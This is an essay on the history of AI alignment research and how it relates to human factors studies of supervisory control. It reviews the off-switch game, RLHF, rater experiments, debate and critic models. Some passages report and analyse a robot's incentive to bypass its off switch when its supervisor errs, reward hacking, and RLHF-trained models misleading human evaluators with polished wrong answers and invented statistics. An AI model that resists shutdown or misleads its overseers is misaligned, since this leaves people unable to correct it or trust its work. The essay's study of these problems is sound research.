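It is less certain that alignment descends from Wiener. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the concern with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, back to cybernetics and to the 1960 essay. However, someone who posted about the essay on LessWrong, the forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, was struck by how strongly it overlapped with the forum's own themes (*Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*). That reaction would be odd if the forum's members had learned those themes from Wiener, so some of them had probably reached the same ideas independently.

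### Institutes, forums and a conference

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He first hoped to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but within a few years he came to think it would be dangerous unless someone worked out how to give it the right goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. The online forum LessWrong opened in 2009, built around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways of doing good, grew over the same years and shared many members with the forum.

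Early alignment researchers came mostly from philosophy, mathematics and programming, and they had in mind a machine far more capable than any person. A human factors researcher could tell them how long an operator stays alert at a control panel, but that matters little if the machine can outwit an operator who is fully alert. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that the Oxford institute studied how future AI systems might learn or carry out humanity's preferences, and that MIRI worked on very advanced AI at a "more philosophical level" and had not focused much on the machine learning of the day.

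In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how this community sustains itself. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, lists the four activities they analysed: building a community through web forums and careers advice, forecasting AI progress, doing safety research, and running prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university group, find the forums, follow careers advice to work on AI safety, join an AI company, and then read new safety research on the same forums. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive give the work its urgency, and prizes draw newcomers towards problems the community already thinks are important.

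Someone could follow that whole path without meeting a human factors researcher. This is an inference, because Ahmed and colleagues were not studying contact with that field. They also described the community in the 2020s, after it had grown large and attracted major donors. In 2005 it was little more than a few institutes and mailing lists. Their paper appeared in a journal issue critical of the AI industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a similar account, in which researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. The community was never completely separate from universities. Bostrom's institute belonged to Oxford, and in 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, started the Center for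 Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

Mainstream AI researchers had also begun to discuss long-term risks. In 2008 and 2009 their professional association, AAAI, held a panel on the subject at the request of its president, Eric Horvitz, who had designed the email assistant LookOut. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought academics, company researchers and people from the older institutes together in Puerto Rico. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the research agenda from the meeting, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it.

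One part of that agenda overlapped with human factors research. Under the heading "Control", Russell and his co-authors asked how people could keep meaningful control of vehicles and weapons, whether "in the loop" or "on the loop". They wanted research on how an automated car should hand over to its driver, and on how to divide tasks within teams of people and computers so that human judgement goes to the decisions where it is most valuable. Human factors researchers had been working on both problems for decades. Yet Russell and his co-authors listed economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods as the disciplines the agenda drew on, and left out human factors. They placed the questions about control among the short-term priorities, alongside self-driving cars and unemployment.

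### A person who knows the reward

Machine learning researchers usually gave a machine its goal as a reward function, a formula that scores what it does. The formula may be wrong. In an example from Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt will dump the dirt and collect it again. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this problem by having the machine infer the reward function from a person's behaviour. It usually assumes that the person ignores the machine and acts as well as possible for their own purposes.

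In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned inverse reinforcement learning into a two-player game. The human and the robot receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, their two actions and a quantity θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a range of possible values and narrows it by watching the human. Because they share the reward, both have a reason to improve the robot's estimate of θ, the human by teaching and the robot by learning.

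Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot learns from that choice and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and each staple 0.51. Without the robot, the human would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude from two staples that the human strongly prefers them, and would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 at first but gains about 4 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to behave differently around a machine that is learning from them.

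"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested whether deliberate teaching helps a simulated robot learn which parts of a grid are valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that simply collected as much reward as possible. The "human" in every trial was an algorithm, so the experiment shows that good teaching would help, but not whether people would teach this way.

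In this version of the game, the human demonstrates first and the robot then works without supervision, so only instructing remains of the five tasks that Sheridan and Hennessy gave the supervisor. But the game does address a problem that Sheridan left unsolved, because it lets a machine learn what people value without an exact statement from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues achieved this by assuming that the human knows θ perfectly but can't write it down. A later paper from the same group, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018), relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally but still described the human as "a full information agent". That description does not fit a night-shift operator who has lost track of the state of the plant.

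### A person with a switch

A robot with a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Researchers from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had tried to remove this incentive by adjusting the robot's utility function, but found they could at best make it indifferent to the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried making the robot uncertain about what the human wants.

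The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but doesn't know U. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the switch. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is then:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the robot's best choice without the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, which here means allowing every good action and stopping every bad one. If the robot thinks that the action might be good or might be bad, Δ is positive. Such a human only ever stops the robot when stopping is better, so a robot that wants what the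 human wants has no reason to resist.

A human who makes mistakes can reverse this result. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. A robot that acts without a supervisor earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. A perfect supervisor stops every bad action and raises the average to 0.9. A supervisor who misses 60% of the bad actions and stops 30% of the good ones gets 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.33, which is worse than having no supervisor.

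| Supervisor | Bad actions missed | Good actions stopped | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Makes frequent errors of both kinds | 60% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Errs less when more is at stake | 1.4% | 30% | 0.62 |

With these stakes, a supervisor helps only if the share of bad actions they stop is more than 1.8 times the share of good actions they stop. These shares are the hit rate and false-alarm rate of signal detection theory, and human factors researchers had been measuring them since the 1950s. The supervisor who makes frequent errors has a d′ of about 0.27, so they can barely tell good actions from bad.

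The testers who refused 13.6% of Anthropic's planted commands would do slightly better than this supervisor. If they also stopped 3% of good actions, the share of permission prompts that ordinary users reject, the average would be 0.44. In this model, someone who approves almost everything does little harm or good. The calculation leaves out the time they spend reviewing actions and any false confidence their approval gives others.

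The supervisor's error rates also affect what the robot should do. With the 60% and 30% error rates, Δ is −0.07, so a robot that knew these rates and cared only about the human's interests would bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted this for extreme cases. They wrote that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

"The Off-Switch Game" models human error by setting the probability that a person allows an action at 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to that person and a larger β means a less reliable human. In this model, people make more mistakes on actions that hardly matter than on important ones. Someone who stops 30% of actions worth +1 has a β of about 1.18 and would allow only about 1.4% of actions worth −5. This person, shown in the last row of the table, is well worth having as a supervisor.

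People in the automation experiments made different errors. Skitka's student participants often followed wrong instructions that they could have caught by checking the gauges. A person who doesn't check can't take account of how much is at stake, so their error rate need not fall as the harm grows. It may even rise if the worst actions are also the rarest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said that their formula represented a very simple kind of error and that real human decisions are hard to model. They left for later work the case where the human is unsure what the robot plans to do, which is the usual situation of an operator who has to take over.

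In "The Off-Switch Game", pressing the switch also ends the problem. Sheridan had warned two years earlier that shutting off automation only seems like an easy solution, because people need time to find out what has gone wrong and recover control, "in some cases much longer than the system designers expect". After the pilot at San Francisco disconnected the autopilot, he still had to land the aircraft.

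Later versions of the game kept the same approach. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworked the case of an irrational human, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that, when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. In both papers, the theorist chooses how unreliable the human is, although researchers could measure this.

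### A person who is expensive to ask

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* moved the discussion from future superintelligence to the machine learning systems of 2016. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. The paper addresses accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. It illustrates five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

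*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists scalable oversight as one of its five problems and defines it as ensuring safe behaviour "even given limited access to the true objective function". For a cleaning robot, the true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours inspecting the office for every training run, so developers use a quicker signal, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide the dirt under a rug. In 2016 the difficulty was a lack of time, since the user could give the right answer after a long enough inspection. The term has since come to cover tasks that people can't easily judge at all.

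Amodei and colleagues treated this as a problem of using limited human oversight well. They suggested training a robot that sees its reward in only 10% of episodes and learns to predict the reward in the others. In a more ambitious version, the robot chooses which episodes to ask about. They also suggested giving the robot general rules instead of individual judgments, or having a top-level system set goals for lower-level ones, so that people would need to judge only the overall result.

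In all of these proposals, the person's careful verdict counts as correct, and the robot has to limit how often it asks for one. A human factors researcher would expect the quality of the verdict to depend on how often the robot asks and on what else the person is doing. Someone who inspects five offices carefully may only glance at the fiftieth, so ten times as many questions would bring less than ten times as much information. Amodei and colleagues recommended letting the robot choose its questions only because it saves effort, but it might also help with this problem. If the robot asks mainly about doubtful cases, problems will be less rare among the cases the person sees, which should make it easier to stay alert.

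"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came closest to supervisory control when it discussed robots that learn by trial and error. A person could check each risky action first, but the robot might act too often or too fast for anyone to judge every action. Wiener and Bainbridge had both made the point about speed, but the passage cites nobody. Amodei and colleagues wanted the robot to judge which actions are risky enough to need approval, and to have something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Horvitz's LookOut had made a similar choice between acting and asking in 1999.

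Amodei and colleagues also surveyed other communities that work on AI safety. They praised a successful effort to mathematically verify an aircraft collision avoidance system, but did not mention research on the pilots and controllers who use such systems. Their definition of an accident refers to the designer but not to an operator, so a crash caused by a crew who misunderstood an autopilot would be hard to classify. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to find aspects of those cases that such frameworks do not adequately address.

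### The route through robotics

Anca Dragan, a roboticist who co-authored the two Berkeley papers and later led AI safety work at Google DeepMind, knew a good deal about people controlling machines. Before the alignment papers, she and Siddhartha Srinivasa had studied shared control, in which a person and a robot steer together. Someone who guides a robot arm with a joystick may struggle to line it up with a cup, so the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. *SAPS* (2026), a paper on robot control, credits Dragan and Srinivasa with formalising this as policy blending, in which an arbitration function combines the two sets of commands. In the simplest case, the arm follows (1 − α) times the person's command plus α times the robot's, and α rises as the robot becomes more confident of its guess.

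Robotics researchers who use this work also read about human–machine cooperation. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) and *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) cite Dragan's papers and those of David Abbink, an engineer who studies how people and machines share control of a task. So human factors research could have reached Berkeley by this route.

The alignment papers show little sign of influence from supervisory control research. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has 26 references, none of them about supervisory control. It cites Dragan and Srinivasa's study of legible motion, which is movement that lets an onlooker tell what a robot is reaching for, for an example of an action that conveys information. It also cites an investigation of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, for the remark that wrong assumptions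 about users often expose software bugs. *The Off-Switch Game* has 13 references, including several on the economics of incentives and none from human factors.

Reference lists can't show what Dragan had read or what she taught her students. But the methods that visibly passed from robotics into alignment were for inferring what a person wants from their actions, and for acting so that the other party can infer one's own goals. Even a fuller transfer might have left out most research on monitoring. A person moving a joystick is already paying attention to the robot arm, so shared control seldom raises the problem of staying alert while a machine works for hours without needing help.

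## 2017 to 2024: alignment experiments with human raters, and older findings repeated

### Paid raters become part of training

The alignment papers of 2016 represented the human with a formula or an algorithm. The next year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind paid people to fill that role. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without giving them a reward function. Such a system may practise for thousands of hours, which makes it impractical for people to score everything it does. The researchers therefore had people judge less than 1% of the practice and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements and score the rest.

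Three processes ran side by side. The learner practised and tried to collect as much predicted reward as it could. The software cut pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long, and sent them to a contractor, who picked the better one, called it a tie or reported being unable to compare them. It then adjusted the reward model to fit all the choices so far. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability:

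P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

A lead of 2 means the person should prefer the first clip 88% of the time, and a lead of 5 means more than 99%.

Contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs, spending three to five seconds on each. After 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Training on the Atari games took 5,500. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in minimum-wage labour, while the computing cost $25. They also made 900 comparisons themselves to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody knew how to write down as a formula.

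The equation for P has the same form as the model of human error in "The Off-Switch Game", so it implies that people almost never get an easy case wrong. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which makes 5% of answers wrong even when the right choice is obvious. This assumption is closer to how people behaved in the automation experiments.

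However, the 10% applied equally to every contractor and every comparison, from the first to the thousandth. A human factors researcher would probably have plotted errors against time, since Mackworth's observers got worse within half an hour. Christiano and colleagues did notice that raters weren't interchangeable. One robot learned unevenly because a contractor departed from the usual working schedule. On most of the Atari games, training on real people's choices often worked only about as well as training on 40% fewer error-free simulated choices, perhaps because of mistakes, disagreements between contractors or their irregular pace. The team also did some ergonomic work on clip length. Raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, so the team looked for the shortest length at which this start-up time no longer mattered.

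When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some learners exploited gaps in the reward model. One that played Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training. This works if people can see what is wrong, as anyone watching those rallies could. OpenAI and other companies later applied RLHF to language models, whose answers about medicine or code are much harder to judge than a rally or a backflip.

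### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise an AI that knew more than they did, but in 2021 no such AI existed for most tasks. Ajeya Cotra suggested "sandwiching" to study the problem early. Experimenters pick a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, and the specialists only grade the results.

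Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant that often made mistakes. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other answered questions from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Everyone answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

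| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four participants with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Specialists (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results are an example of complementarity, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. The students in the 1999 automation bias experiment, by contrast, scored about the same as their aid would have by itself.

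The two results are compatible because the tasks were so different. Bowman's participants had no joystick task to divide their attention. They could repeat a question to the assistant, or clear its memory and start again. The assistant was also wrong too often for anyone to settle into trusting it. Even the 1993 experiment on complacency found that people monitored well when monitoring was their only task.

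Bowman's participants learned to rely on the assistant for historical facts and definitions but to distrust its arithmetic and its long chains of reasoning. Lee and See had called this kind of selective trust specificity, and it repeats an old finding. The participants could learn it because the researchers showed them the correct answer after every question. Bowman and colleagues admitted that this removed one of the main difficulties of scalable oversight, since supervisors can't be shown correct answers that nobody knows.

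One participant preferred to collect facts before asking for an answer, saying this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues wrote that their participants appeared to have "informally reproduced" the result of a 2021 HCI experiment led by Gagan Bansal, in which people did worse if they saw the AI's answer before attempting the problem. The alignment researchers credited the earlier work, which came from HCI rather than human factors.

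The assistant's effect on calibration was mixed. On the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so slight underconfidence became slight overconfidence. When their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. On the stories, they were underconfident without help, but with help their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. Some participants accepted plausible-sounding false claims that they could not check. Skitka and colleagues had counted such errors of commission in 1999, but Bowman and colleagues only gave examples.

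The experiment was small, with five people per task, and the researchers excluded one person from each group for scoring too high alone (84% and 89%). The design requires participants who need help, but excluding the most able also hides cases where help makes no difference. The results are outdated as a measure of AI, since current models score above 90% on the exam questions, but there is less reason to think that people have changed.

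### Critics that point out mistakes

A second approach is to show the rater a list of possible mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labelers at OpenAI to find everything wrong with short summaries, with no time limit. The summaries came from a model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. In half of the conditions, the labeler also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click.

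Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. With help, they also rated the model's own summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. In signal detection terms, they might have become better at spotting flaws or just readier to report them. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted critiques and 71% of the assisted ones to be valid. Assisted labelers made more critiques, so the number of invalid ones per summary also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Both changes probably occurred, but the rise from 27% to 45% is too large to attribute only to a greater readiness to report flaws.

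How labelers handled flaws that the model missed is less clear. Labelers with help submitted about 50% more critiques than those without, but the number they took from the model was about equal to the number that unassisted labelers wrote. They therefore seem to have written only about half as many of their own. The model may have already made the points they would have made, or they may have stopped looking once the list ended, which would be an error of omission. Skitka and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations because they separately counted the events that the aid failed to mention, whereas the 45% combines the flaws that the model pointed out with those it missed.

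The result is therefore related to the earlier one but does not repeat it. Both studies found that an aid helps when it is right, but only the 1999 experiment measured the harm to performance when it flags nothing. Saunders and colleagues did warn that labelers might trust a model too much, and they recommended research on human cognitive errors and on models that mislead their supervisors.

Two years later, another OpenAI team tried the idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of programs. So that they would know what the bugs were, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code from ChatGPT and describe each as if they had caught it in review. Other contractors, from the pool OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience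 with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its critique often deleted comments and less often added any. Their reviews were more thorough than those by people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those by people working alone. So the reviewers removed some false alarms and kept others. Keeping them looks like the same error of commission that the students made in 1999, in a milder form and among people with relevant experience and plenty of time.

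Like the operator Bainbridge described, the reviewers had to check a machine that was better at the job than they were. Her operator could not verify a decision in time, but a reviewer can run the program, and it is often easier to confirm that a given line contains a bug than to find the bug among a hundred lines. Much of the hope for scalable oversight depends on confirming a problem being easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that this does not hold for every task, and gave the example of a plan to solve climate change.

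OpenAI's team also ran CriticGPT on training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. When it reported a problem, the team showed the critique to another person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw flawless-rated answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the people shown critiques saw only answers it had already picked out, and the 24% may include cases where they agreed with a false critique.

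McAleese and colleagues also warned that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones that all raters share. Suppose three raters each judge 20% of answers wrongly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is then wrong only 10.4% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes because they read the same false critique, the vote is wrong 20% of the time. Human factors researchers had studied how a misleading aid affects its operator, but in alignment work a model trained on the raters' votes can also learn the aid's errors.

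### Arguments for both sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for different answers in front of a human judge. They hoped each AI would expose the other's false claims, so that the judge could decide questions too hard to answer alone.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a first step towards this with arguments written by people. Fourteen writers read stories from QuALITY and argued for one of two answers, quoting up to three short passages as evidence. For each judge who chose their answer, they earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and earned 40 cents for each correct answer. Over three rounds, the judges alternated between seeing the story alone, the story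 with the quotations, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

Quotations from the story helped judges, but adding arguments to them did not help further. On the questions with the most carefully chosen wrong answers, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Judges slightly favoured longer arguments, whether or not they were true. In pilot tests, giving judges 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference, which suggests that they were not too rushed to weigh the arguments. The writers also never answered each other, which might have made their arguments less useful. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), from the same group, added a round of rebuttals, but judges still did no better than those who saw no arguments.

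In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges reported that they distrusted the arguments and ignored them, some from the start and others after an argument had misled them. Parasuraman and Riley had called this disuse, and arguments that are false half the time give people much the same reason to stop listening as an unreliable alarm does. But ignoring the arguments did the judges no measurable harm here, so it may have been a sensible choice. The preference for quotations also fits Lee and See's advice to show people what a system's output rests on, because quotations let judges check the story instead of relying on someone else's interpretation of it.

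Later debate experiments, often with a language model as the judge, had more encouraging results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge answered 65.7% of hard questions correctly after a debate and 56.7% after hearing a single adviser argue for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) continues this research. But experiments with a model as the judge can't show how far people would be misled.

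### Training that rewards persuasion

Parrish's writers earned money by persuading judges. RLHF similarly rewards a language model for answers that raters approve, including some that are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

The researchers trained small open models on QuALITY, a reading task, and on programming problems, and had people judge 250 questions from each task before and after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, given the story and the model's argument. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. The training signal for reading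 came from a reward model. For programming, it was whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because the researchers had seen that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted | Share of all judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
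| Reading, reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely changed. In the first, the readers were wrong more than half the time after the model was trained. The raters were no less careful after training. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

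Training changed the kind of mistake the model made. Before training, the argument for a wrong answer could contradict itself, but afterward the arguments were consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. The wrong programs were harder to read, had fewer of the common errors people look for first, and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. Suppose raters accept 10% of clumsy wrong answers and 70% of polished ones. If half of a model's wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished, raters accept 40% of them. If training raises the polished share to 90%, they accept 64%, even though they are as careful as before.

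The experiment has serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on it and found that the code had cut the stories short before they reached the model. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Neither network could learn which answers were true, so they could learn little except what was persuasive.

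Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading set-ups with whole stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but it did not lose accuracy to gain reward. They did not repeat the trials with people. In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team defended the set-up as realistic. They wrote that many companies shorten inputs to save computing power and that real raters have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues accept that RLHF creates an incentive to mislead. They also found less wrong with the programming experiment, where the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions, and would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result.

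The trials with people are still good evidence that a model trained to please a judge who can't check its answers can also fool human evaluators who try hard, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled people far less often.

RLHF can select for misleading answers without anyone intending it, and developers who check a few examples themselves may be misled too. Older automation has no close counterpart. In the 1993 experiment, the system missed faults on a schedule that took no account of where the person was looking, and an autopilot doesn't change its failures according to which ones the crew overlooked before. Bainbridge came closest when she warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, but that is a side effect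 of the system doing its job well. Lee and See warned designers against raising trust for its own sake, which is something a designer does knowingly.

A better comparison might be with human staff, whose supervision gave supervisory control its name. Employees learn which reports please their manager, and some learn to write those reports regardless of the facts. When Sheridan and Hennessy explained the analogy in 1984, they had no reason to extend it to machines that learn what the supervisor likes to hear.

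The difference affects how long a fix lasts. A designer can move a warning light that pilots overlook, and the improvement should last. But if a developer trains raters to catch a type of error they overlook, the next round of model training may favour another type that they still miss. Human factors methods could find the first blind spot, but someone would have to keep applying them as the model changed.

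### Two appeals for help

Before most of these experiments, the alignment researchers Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who both worked at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that their field needed outside help with the human side of the problem. Developers planned to train AI on people's answers to questions about what they want. Those answers depend on people's reasoning, emotions and biases, so errors in them could end up in the AI. Irving and Askell thought that only experiments could show how serious this was. They suggested starting without any machine learning, by having people play the debaters as well as the judge.

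"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" argued that machine learning researchers lacked the training to run alignment experiments with human raters well. It named experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology as the relevant disciplines, with neuroscience and law as neighbouring fields, but did not mention human factors among them. It did credit HCI with the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine. Human factors specialists could still have answered the paper's call for social scientists, because many of them, including Mackworth and Bainbridge, were psychologists by training. But a reader of the paper would not have learned that some psychologists had spent decades running experiments on people who judge a machine's output.

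When OpenAI announced the paper, Irving and Askell wrote that the company was hiring full-time social science researchers and holding regular discussions with a research centre for the behavioural sciences. Some later rater studies took up their questions. Parrish and colleagues ran almost the same experiment that Irving and Askell had described, with people writing the arguments, and Askell co-authored the Bowman study.

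The second appeal came from human factors in the same year. At a human factors conference in Canberra, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2019) presented *Humanising non-human systems*, a paper on the design of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, has worked on road, rail and aviation safety.

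In the journal article *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) considered what each of fifteen categories of human factors methods could contribute to the design of an imaginary AGI called Prometheus. They concluded that every category could contribute, though some methods would need extending. Prometheus comes from a book by Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2016 research agenda that had left human factors off its list of disciplines. Salmon and his co-authors had evidently read some of the literature on AI risk, even if few AI risk researchers were reading the human factors literature.

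In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, a later conference paper on uncrewed combat aircraft, Salmon, McLean and colleagues wrote that there was little evidence of human factors contributing to AGI development programmes. Salmon, Baber and colleagues (2023) repeated the observation in *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* and collected the views of ten researchers. The researchers broadly agreed that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. They proposed working with AGI developers, presenting human factors research to other disciplines, and applying human factors methods from the first design to daily operation.

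Finding "little evidence" of influence is weaker than finding no influence. AI companies publish only part of how they design their systems, and a specialist at one of them might leave no public trace. The statement also depends on what counts as human factors. By May 2023, when the article appeared, Bowman and colleagues had discussed research on how people make decisions with AI, most of it from human-computer interaction and machine learning.

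The two appeals also had somewhat different aims. Irving and Askell wanted to know how well people judge and how to ask them better questions, because people's answers become training data. Salmon and colleagues wanted a part in designing the whole system and managing its risks. The abstracts of their 2021 and 2023 articles don't mention raters, debate or RLHF, the areas where an alignment team could most easily have used their help. Neither side published where the other was likely to look. Irving and Askell's paper appeared in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, and Salmon's articles appeared in *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Manufacturing & Service Industries*.

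The abstract of the 2023 article describes its ten contributors as "working in AI safety". They came from human factors and closely related fields. One was Missy Cummings, a former US Navy pilot known for research on how one person can supervise several drones. The description is fair if AI safety means any work on making AI safe. But researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic used the same term for their own field, so counting AI safety papers by how their authors describe themselves would include this one and make the two fields look closer than they were.

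## Since 2024: human attention as a limit on overseeing AI

In most of the experiments with raters, a person judged one piece of work at a time, such as a summary, a short program or an argument about a story. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete a task, and any one of them can do damage. OpenAI's contractors spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program, and nobody could spend that long on every command an agent runs. Researchers still ask whether people can judge an AI's work, but they have also begun to ask how much of it people will look at.

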